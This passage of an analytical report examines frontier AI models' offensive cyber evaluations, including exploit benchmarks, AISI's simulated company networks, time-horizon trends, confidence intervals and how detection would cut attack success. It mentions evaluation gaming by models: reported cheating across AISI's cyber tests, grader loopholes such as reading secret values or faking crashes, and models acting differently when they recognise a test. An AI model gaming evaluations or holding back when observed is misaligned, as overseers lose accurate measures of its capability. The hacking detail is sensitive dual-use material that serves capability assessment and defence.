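| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 | 5 runs (10 for older models), 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | 5 runs, 50 million |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 | 5 runs, 50 million |

AISI gives a data analyst as an example of someone at the lowest level. The boundaries between levels have moved slightly over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put apprentice tasks at less than one year of experience.

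The limit at the upper two levels is 20 times higher, presumably because 2.5 million tokens can be too few to test a model fairly on a hard task. The choice of limit does not always change how models compare. When AISI matched open-weight models with closed models of similar skill, it got the same matches with 50 million tokens on the full suite as with 2.5 million on the subset.

Models have progressed quickly through the levels. In late 2023, they solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best models solved 50%.

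### The expert-level results

In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. That average could mean that it solves about three-quarters of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, or that it solves every task about three times in four. In the second case, an attacker could use it to solve nearly every task by retrying after failures.

AISI then tested GPT-5.5. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

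Mythos Preview's score had therefore fallen from 73% to 68.6%. Neither AISI's April report nor its later post on time horizons explains the drop, but their results make a change of checkpoint an unlikely cause, because the newer checkpoint produced stronger cyber results than the old one.

Chance could easily explain the difference. If the expert level had only the subset's eight tasks, with five attempts at each, every success in those 40 attempts would be worth 2.5 points, and the 4.4-point drop would amount to fewer than two successes. With more expert tasks, each success would count for less, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the average would still be less certain than if every attempt were independent.

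The tasks may also have changed slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports 95 tasks in the suite when GPT-5.5 was tested, one fewer than AISI's later figure. The drop is most likely due to chance, a small change in the tasks, or both. The drop is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had become less capable, and the 2.8-point lead is also weak evidence that GPT-5.5 was better.

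### ExploitGym

ExploitGym uses 898 real vulnerabilities rather than puzzles, in which someone has planted a flaw for the model to find. Of these vulnerabilities, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video-processing software FFmpeg. Another 185 come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

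Wang and colleagues give the model the program's source code, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, so the model does not have to find the vulnerability itself. It has to use these to write an exploit that runs commands with privileges it should not have. To prove that the exploit works, the model must retrieve a flag that it can access only with those privileges.

Each model had one two-hour attempt per task. In the May 2026 scores, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities (17%), GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%), and GPT-5.4 for 54. The other four models each exploited 15 or fewer.

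Both leading models captured far more flags than this, 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. In the remaining cases, they exploited a different vulnerability from the one in the task. Sometimes they came across a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally they abandoned the assigned bug as hopeless and searched the program for a new one. Wang and colleagues leave these cases out because they want to compare models on the same bugs, and because a model may already have information about flaws in old software. The flag counts are arguably a better measure of danger, since an attacker can use any flaw that works, and by that measure the two models are much closer.

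Wang and colleagues use AI agents to read the transcripts and decide which flaw a model used. They checked these AI judges against two human experts on 58 runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge credited an exploit that had used an unrelated bug. For most models, both judges scored every success and people settled the disagreements. Only the Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so that model's score of 157 may be slightly too high.

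The headline results also come from programs with their standard protections turned off. One such protection moves a program's data to unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker cannot know where it is. When Wang and colleagues turned the protections on and re-ran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The lower numbers are more relevant to well-maintained computers, which have such protections on.

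These figures are not upper limits on what the models can solve. Each model had one attempt and no specialist tools, and all the models together solved 239 tasks when some six-hour runs are included. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some of the 898 bugs may not be exploitable.

### ExploitBench and the joint government test

Lee and Brumley think pass-or-fail scoring hides too much. A model that can only crash a browser is a very different threat from one that can take it over, so ExploitBench records how far a model gets instead of counting only complete exploits. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, all reported since the start of 2024, and keeps all of V8's normal protections on.

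Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model only has to reach the faulty code. In the second, it has to make the program misbehave in a way that the repaired version does not. In the third, it gains limited control inside V8, and in the fourth it gets past the sandbox, a barrier meant to confine the damage. In the top tier, it runs code of its choice.

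A program checks every step, with no AI judge. For example, to test whether a model can read off-limits memory, the grader hides a random number there and checks whether the model's exploit returns it. The grader repeats each check three times with different values, so an exploit that relies on a lucky guess fails.

The model receives the patch for each bug, which shows what the developers changed to fix it. ExploitBench therefore tests attacks on machines whose owners have not yet installed an available update. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight publicly available models reached it in the standard harness, although GPT-5.5 did so once in OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview cost an average of about $204 per run, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

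GPT-5.5 is close behind Mythos Preview in ExploitGym's headline results but far behind in ExploitBench. Most of this difference disappears when the conditions are similar. On ExploitGym's V8 tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview solved 17 and GPT-5.5 solved 3. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 exploits to Mythos Preview's 12 with protections off and 8 to 3 with them on, so which model writes exploits better depends on the software under attack.

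ExploitBench also shows that the same harness can raise the score of one developer's model and lower the score of another's. Lee and Brumley added prompts during runs, for instance to tell a model to submit what it had or to continue when it stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 bugs instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to 8, and its runs also had more technical failures.

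The British and American institutes used ExploitBench in their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models reached the top tier on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The percentage evidently includes credit for the lower tiers, so a score of 32% does not mean that a model can take over a browser in a third of cases.

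AISI owns both the narrow suite and The Last Ones, the other test that the two institutes gave Kimi K3. ExploitBench is a public test owned by academic researchers, and ExploitGym is also academic. AISI has published Inspect Cyber, its software for building and running such tests, but withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

### Turning pass rates into a time horizon

A pass rate depends on which tasks are in the suite, so adding 20 easy puzzles would raise every model's score. A time horizon is meant to avoid this by expressing a model's ability in terms of human working time. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for software tasks in general, and AISI applies it to hacking.

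AISI first estimates how long each task in its narrow suite would take a human expert. It timed real experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all of them. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, describes the decline:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b(\ln t - \ln h)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

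Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *P(t)* is the model's chance of success. The curve uses the logarithm of the time, so going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10 hours. The other two numbers, *h* and *b*, come from fitting the curve to the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

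Suppose a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and a *b* of 1. On a 15-minute task, *t/h* is 1/4 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, *t/h* is 4 and the chance of success is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. In general, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* were 2, success would fall more steeply around the one-hour mark, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

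The same model can thus have a horizon of an hour or 15 minutes, depending on the success rate used. AISI focuses on 80%. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite.

CAISI calculates its combined scores with an approach inspired by item response theory, a family of methods for marking exams. These methods use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. The scores therefore don't require data on how long humans take on the tasks. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance (even odds) would rise to about 91% (odds of 10 to 1). Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the other models'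 because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared at that time.

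The gap between the two estimates becomes large within a year. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be a little over two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

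Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new, faster trend. It also said its curve describes past results and is not a forecast or a law.

The estimate of 4.7 months does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

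This agreement makes it unlikely that the trend comes from something peculiar to AISI's tasks. But all three groups use METR's method, so they share its assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. AISI admits that models struggle with some things people do quickly and have no trouble with others that people find hard. GPT-5.5's results seem to be an example. It failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, but it solved five of the six longest tasks in the suite every time, even with a much lower token limit.

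### What a single task leaves out

A model can score well on single skills and still be unlikely to complete a whole attack. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model succeeds at each 90% of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the model can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, it completes each step 99% of the time and the whole attack about 90% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on how well the model notices its mistakes and recovers from them, which single-skill puzzles hardly test.

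Single tasks also give the model information that an attacker would have to find out. The model can assume that a puzzle has a solution, so it knows that it is worth continuing. In ExploitGym it also knows which bug to use, and in ExploitBench it sees the fix as well. An attacker facing a bank's network does not know which of several thousand machines has a weakness, or whether any does. This makes the tests easier than real attacks in one respect, but they are harder in another, because a model that has to exploit one particular bug may fail where an attacker would look for an easier one.

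### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and full marks

A model may have seen the answers during training, which uses huge amounts of text from the internet. Some of the Linux bugs in ExploitGym come from a Google programme whose entries include complete exploits and detailed explanations, and a model that remembered one of these could score without working out the exploit itself. The AI judges are told to reject copies of known public exploits, and many of the other bugs have no complete exploit available to copy.

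ExploitBench's code and the transcripts of the publicly available models' runs are public, so future models may learn from them. The random numbers in its grader stop a model from repeating a memorised answer but would not stop it from reusing a memorised method. AISI's private tasks are safer from leaks, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes.

Testers' mistakes can lower a model's score by making a task unsolvable, or raise it by leaving a loophole. In early versions of ExploitBench, a model could have read the grader's secret values from the disk or faked a crash, but Lee and Brumley closed both loopholes. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Models that search patiently for weaknesses in a network may also find the ones testers created by accident.

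A horizon is also hard to estimate when a model solves even the longest tasks, because AISI needs to see where the model begins to fail. Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few of the six have timings from real people. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. These results give almost no evidence of where the fitted curve should start to fall, so a horizon of 15 hours might fit them about as well as one of 50. AISI's estimates for the newest models therefore have very wide upper margins.

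AISI limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. Without this limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate these horizons. GPT-5.5 solved all but one of the long tasks on every attempt under the limit, and it solved the remaining one on every attempt without it. So for the newest models, the horizon increasingly measures how much they can do on a small token budget, and an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would not face the same limit.

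## Can a model attack a whole company network?

Yes, a model can attack a whole company network if the network is small and nobody is guarding it. In 2026, models took over three of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish without human help. AISI had planted weaknesses in the first two and given them no defences. The third had much stronger protection, but none of the three had a security team.

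*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) argues that public capture-the-flag tasks leave out most of the monitoring that a real attacker has to worry about. It describes ranges with a mix of operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. The ranges AISI used in spring 2026 still lacked defensive tools.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a company with about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and work out how an unfamiliar program behaves. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones to score a model's progress. AISI built a complete route to the database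 into the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The personal blog monkfrom.earth describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system with seven steps.

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April but could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI noted that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

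GPT-5.5 followed at the end of the month. AISI first reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

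Models from two companies thus reached a similar level within weeks of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, other developers' models should reach that level too, even if no one trains them to hack. By August, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, according to UK AISI and CAISI, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

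### Average steps and complete attacks

For each model tested on The Last Ones, AISI reports how many attempts it finished and how many of the 32 steps it completed on average. Suppose one model stops at step 22 in every attempt, while another finishes three attempts out of ten and stops at step 18 in the other seven. Both average about 22 steps, but only the second model steals the data.

Mythos Preview's April results look much like the second model's. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's failed attempts therefore got only a little further on average than Opus 4.6's attempts, although this compares Mythos Preview's worst attempts with all of Opus 4.6's.

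The average is more useful for comparing weaker models, because most of them never finish and would score zero on completions. It also includes every attempt, so one lucky run affects it less. Completions are closer to what a victim would care about, although an intruder who stops at step 22 may already have stolen many passwords.

The average is also flawed because it counts every step equally. One very hard step can stop a model that could complete most of the later ones. AISI adds that the step count doesn't show why a model stalled. It may have lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long operation.

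When a model completes a test, testers also need to check how it did so. In July 2026, AISI wrote that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test has not shown that it can carry out the intended attack.

### What ten attempts can support

Ten attempts are too few to measure Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones precisely. If the model would finish 20% of attempts in the long run under the same conditions, it would still finish three or more out of ten about a third of the time.

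A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method looks for two rates. The lower limit, *p*<sub>L</sub>, is the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, *p*<sub>U</sub>, is the rate at which it would succeed three times or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

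$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\,p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

Each term is the probability of exactly *k* successes in ten independent attempts. Solving the equations gives about 7% and 65%. The same method gives the other intervals in this table.

| Published (2026) | Range | Model | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
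|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| April | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, updated figure | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| August | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
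| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 overlap heavily. Two equally good versions of a model would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The doubling from April to May is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The Cooling Tower result strengthens the case, because the newer checkpoint finished a range that the older one could not.

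Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the attack, because that takes only one genuine completion. They are also enough to separate a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. But they are too few to rank GPT-5.5 against Mythos Preview, and a bank cannot use them to tell whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in two.

The exact success rate matters less if an attacker can keep retrying. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, a model would have about a 50% chance of finishing at least one of ten attempts. This assumes nobody notices the failed attempts, which is true on The Last Ones but may well be false elsewhere.

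The intervals also cover only repeated attempts on the same network. A thousand more attempts at The Last Ones would measure the success rate there very precisely, but AISI would still have tested only one network of that design. To learn what share of company networks a model could take over, testers would need many different networks, which are expensive to build.

### How results rise with the token budget

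On The Last Ones, all the models AISI had tested by April completed more steps on average as their token budgets grew, up to the largest budget each one received. GPT-5.5 was also still improving at 100 million tokens, monkfrom.earth reports. According to AISI, recent models gain the most from higher limits, so the gap between old and new models tends to widen as the budget rises.

In a long attack, the model has to read the output of every command, and it uses many tokens on routes that lead nowhere. A complete run can involve far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness summarizes the earlier work and the model continues from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes this as a way to support long runs.

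AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten such attempts would cost about $850, so an attacker with access to a similar model could easily afford to exceed AISI's limit.

The older models' results are also less certain at large token budgets. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never got more than 10 million, so their final scores reflect a smaller budget than Mythos Preview's.

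AISI found that raising the token limits also changes how fast the most capable models appear to be improving. A test with a small budget may show slow progress only because it stops the newest models early. But more tokens do not help every model equally. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardened range, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that the network has three separately administered parts, one each for corporate work, management, and research and development. Staff log in through a single sign-on system, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. Software on the machines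 looks for signs of attack.

The NCSC helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, based on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. If so, the testers did not know in advance that anyone could solve the range.

The model had access to the network but no account on it. Its task was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and, as proof, recover a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it the goal but no hints about how to achieve it.

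AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. The model solved the range the first time AISI used it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11 of 12. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the remaining run short. AISI excluded that run, so it could report that both models solved the range in every completed run. This seems fair, since the model did not cause the interruption. The exclusion also makes little difference, because counting the run as a failure would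 still give 11 of 12, with an interval of about 62% to nearly 100%.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the limit on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two models succeed about equally often, but the newer one takes a little over a third of the time and costs about 40% as much.

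GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Mathur does not say how many attempts it made, but its difference from GPT-6.2 Astra would be convincing even if there had been very few. If Sol had made only three attempts to Astra's 12, and the two models were equally good, the chance that all three failures in those 15 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

The Astra models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed ideas about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test those ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. Zero Energy was much closer to research than The Last Ones, because the models had to discover whether a route existed at all rather than find one that an expert had laid.

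The Astra models are probably more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. Infosecurity Magazine concludes that they are far more capable, but AISI's results contain no direct comparison. Mythos Preview's published scores come from the two easier ranges, and AISI was still planning to test other companies' models on Zero Energy when it announced the result. AISI wrote of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol supports that claim, at least for OpenAI's models.

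### AISI's conditions and the claim of a floor

AISI listed many caveats to the Zero Energy result. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems and responds to alarms. In April, AISI had said that its future ranges would have active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to anything the models did. The median run took 15 hours, so a competent team would have had some time to notice the intruder.

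The Windows systems were also weaker than they could have been. AISI had turned off a group of virtualisation-based protections because they did not work well when one virtual machine ran inside another, as the simulation required. These include Credential Guard, which shields login secrets from the rest of a machine. The systems also had no security patches from September 2026 or later, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. That is not unusual for a real company, but the result does not apply to a fully patched network.

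The most awkward condition is the misconfigured router, which let the models skip a whole stage of the intended attack. They could reach protected internal machines directly, without first taking over the outward-facing ones, though they still had no login details. AISI, whose review of the range had missed the error, describes this starting position as "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. The error probably does not fully explain the Astra models' success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

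Other conditions could have made the test easier or harder. The network was small and had no clutter of old systems, which made it easier to explore, but it also had no real employees to deceive and no forgotten servers with old passwords. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage accounts and logins. AISI gave the models no internet access during the tests, so they could not look anything up. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

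AISI nevertheless describes the result as a minimum that a model could exceed with human guidance. According to The Jakarta Post, AISI believes, based on the new behaviour it observed, that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has shared. The perfect scores also suggest this, because when a model succeeds in every run, the test cannot show how much harder a network it could have handled.

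The result sets a minimum for how well these models can do on the network AISI actually ran, with that router, but not on the network AISI meant to build, where they would first have had to get past the outward-facing machines. The goal was also narrow, since the models had to recover one administrator's password but did not have to steal the research or disrupt the company.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from starting positions outside and inside the network. The router fault will have mattered a great deal if the Astra models succeed only from inside, but little if they succeed from both positions.

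### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

The models that solved Zero Energy run on OpenAI's servers, behind its filters. Anyone who downloaded an equally capable open-weight model could remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Defenders therefore have as long to prepare as open models take to match the best closed ones.

AISI estimated this delay in July 2026 by matching each open model with an older closed model of similar skill. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed like Opus 4.6 on the narrow suite. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the delay there was four months. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so the delay was seven months. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than puzzles.

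DeepSeek V4-Pro's relative performance depended heavily on the test. It matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow suite, five months after that model's release, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek V4-Pro and not among the leading models. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $1.19, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

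The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, with its weights due by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment of the model on August 12. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Kimi K3 finished the range in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in. AISI had written almost exactly the same about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which would suggest that it was little more than three months behind.

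But a single completion is weak evidence. The average number of steps is probably a better comparison, because it uses all ten attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, much closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22. Opus 4.6 was five months old at the time, so by this measure Kimi K3 falls within AISI's range of four to seven months.

In the newest estimate, made in December, the NCSC's Haigh cited AISI's reporting of a delay of four to six months and expected open models comparable to the Astra models to appear during 2027. That delay, counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, would end between mid-March and mid-May.

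That date depends on open models matching the unusually large gains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether they would. Kimi K3's one completion suggests that they can match at least part of those gains. No open model has a published result on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong closed model from July, failed to solve it.

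## What do the results say about real attackers?

AISI's range results do not measure how much a real attacker gains from a model. The evidence on that comes from one randomised trial with 2025 models, a few hacking contests and reports of actual break-ins. It suggests that by late 2026 AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, mostly against weaknesses defenders already knew about.

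### Uplift as a difference

Attacker uplift, *U*, is the success rate of an attacker who has the model minus the success rate of the same attacker with only the tools already available:

$$U = P(\text{success}\mid\text{attacker, existing tools, model}) - P(\text{success}\mid\text{attacker, existing tools})$$

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study human performance call any measurable gain from AI access "uplift", while AI safety researchers care mainly about gains that create or increase a risk.

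A range result is the success rate of a model working alone on a test network. It doesn't measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's success rate from using the model, which can vary widely between attackers. Suppose a model finishes a range in 60% of attempts. With that model, an intelligence agency that already breaks into 90% of its targets might reach 92%, an uplift of 2 percentage points, while a beginner who succeeds 1% of the time might reach 30%, an uplift of 29 points.

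The tools already available to attackers also keep improving. Since June 2026 they have included GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its cyber capabilities as equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6. A criminal who has downloaded GLM-5.2 gains less from a new closed model than one who has no model.

The success rate per target also leaves out how many targets an attacker can try. For example, a gang that breaks into 5% of the firms it attacks might attack 20 firms a month by hand and get into one. If an AI agent let it attack 400 a month at the same success rate, it would get into 20. The formula above would put the uplift at zero, even though the gang would have 20 times as many victims.

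### Which way the tests err

AISI's ranges have no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's network. In 2025, Anthropic listed the performance of AI attackers against actively defended networks as a subject for more research, and AISI has not tested this in its published ranges since. RAND argues that evaluations now need live defenders, but warns that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

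Switching off the safeguards also makes the test easier, since a criminal using OpenAI's public product would face them. It makes much less difference for an open-weight model. In comments on Zero Energy that Mathur quotes, AISI says a real attacker also has to get into the network and then avoid or outpace the security team.

The test networks are small, which probably makes the tests easier on balance, although a large company also has more forgotten servers and careless administrators. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

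Other test conditions, such as the token budget, limit the model's performance. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular skill to get this gain.

Testing a model in a plain harness can also lead testers to badly underestimate what it can do. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which groups of agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Agents that worked separately found 21, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens.

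AISI also tests the models without a human partner. A skilled person might, for example, have helped Mythos Preview get past the office systems that stopped it on Cooling Tower in April.

A model that recognises a test may score too high because it persists with a hard problem, assuming that testers made it solvable, or because it attacks more freely, expecting no real victim. It may also score too low because it holds back, expecting someone to read the transcript. Testers cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened.

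Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so a firm cannot correct a range score for them. For a bank with a good security team, the lack of defenders in the range probably has the largest effect. For a firm whose network nobody monitors at night, that lack may make little difference, and the score could well be too low.

### What detection could do to a success rate

A simple calculation shows how much defenders might matter. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely these models are to be detected on a real network.

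Take an attack of 32 steps, as on The Last Ones, and suppose that the model would finish it 60% of the time if nobody were watching. Now suppose that each step carries a 5% chance of detection, independent of the other steps, and that detection ends the attack. A run that would otherwise have succeeded has to escape 32 times in a row:

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19 \qquad\qquad 0.60 \times 0.19 \approx 0.12$$

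About 19% of the otherwise successful runs survive, and the success rate falls from 60% to about 12%. The result is very sensitive to the chance of detection at each step:

| Chance of detection per step | Successful runs that escape | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Real detection is not independent from step to step, because much depends on whether anyone is watching at all. Suppose that half of all firms never notice anything, while the other half have a 10% chance of noticing each step. The average chance per step is still 5%, but now 52% of the runs escape detection and the overall success rate is 31%. Nearly all the successes are against firms that never notice anything, and such a firm would overestimate its safety if it used the average.

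Dependence between steps can also help the defender. An analyst may ignore one odd login but start looking for an intruder after the third, which makes each later step riskier for the attacker. Some steps are also easier to notice than others. For example, copying a whole password store is much more conspicuous than opening a file.

Detection stops an attack only if someone reads the alert, believes it and cuts the intruder off in time. According to figures from the security company CrowdStrike, cited in *When machines attack*, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others. An alert that sits unread for two hours would be of little use against them.

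Even a 12% success rate may be enough for a criminal who does not care which firm he robs. If he tries ten similar firms and the outcomes are independent, he has about a 71% chance of getting into at least one.

### Studies of people with and without AI

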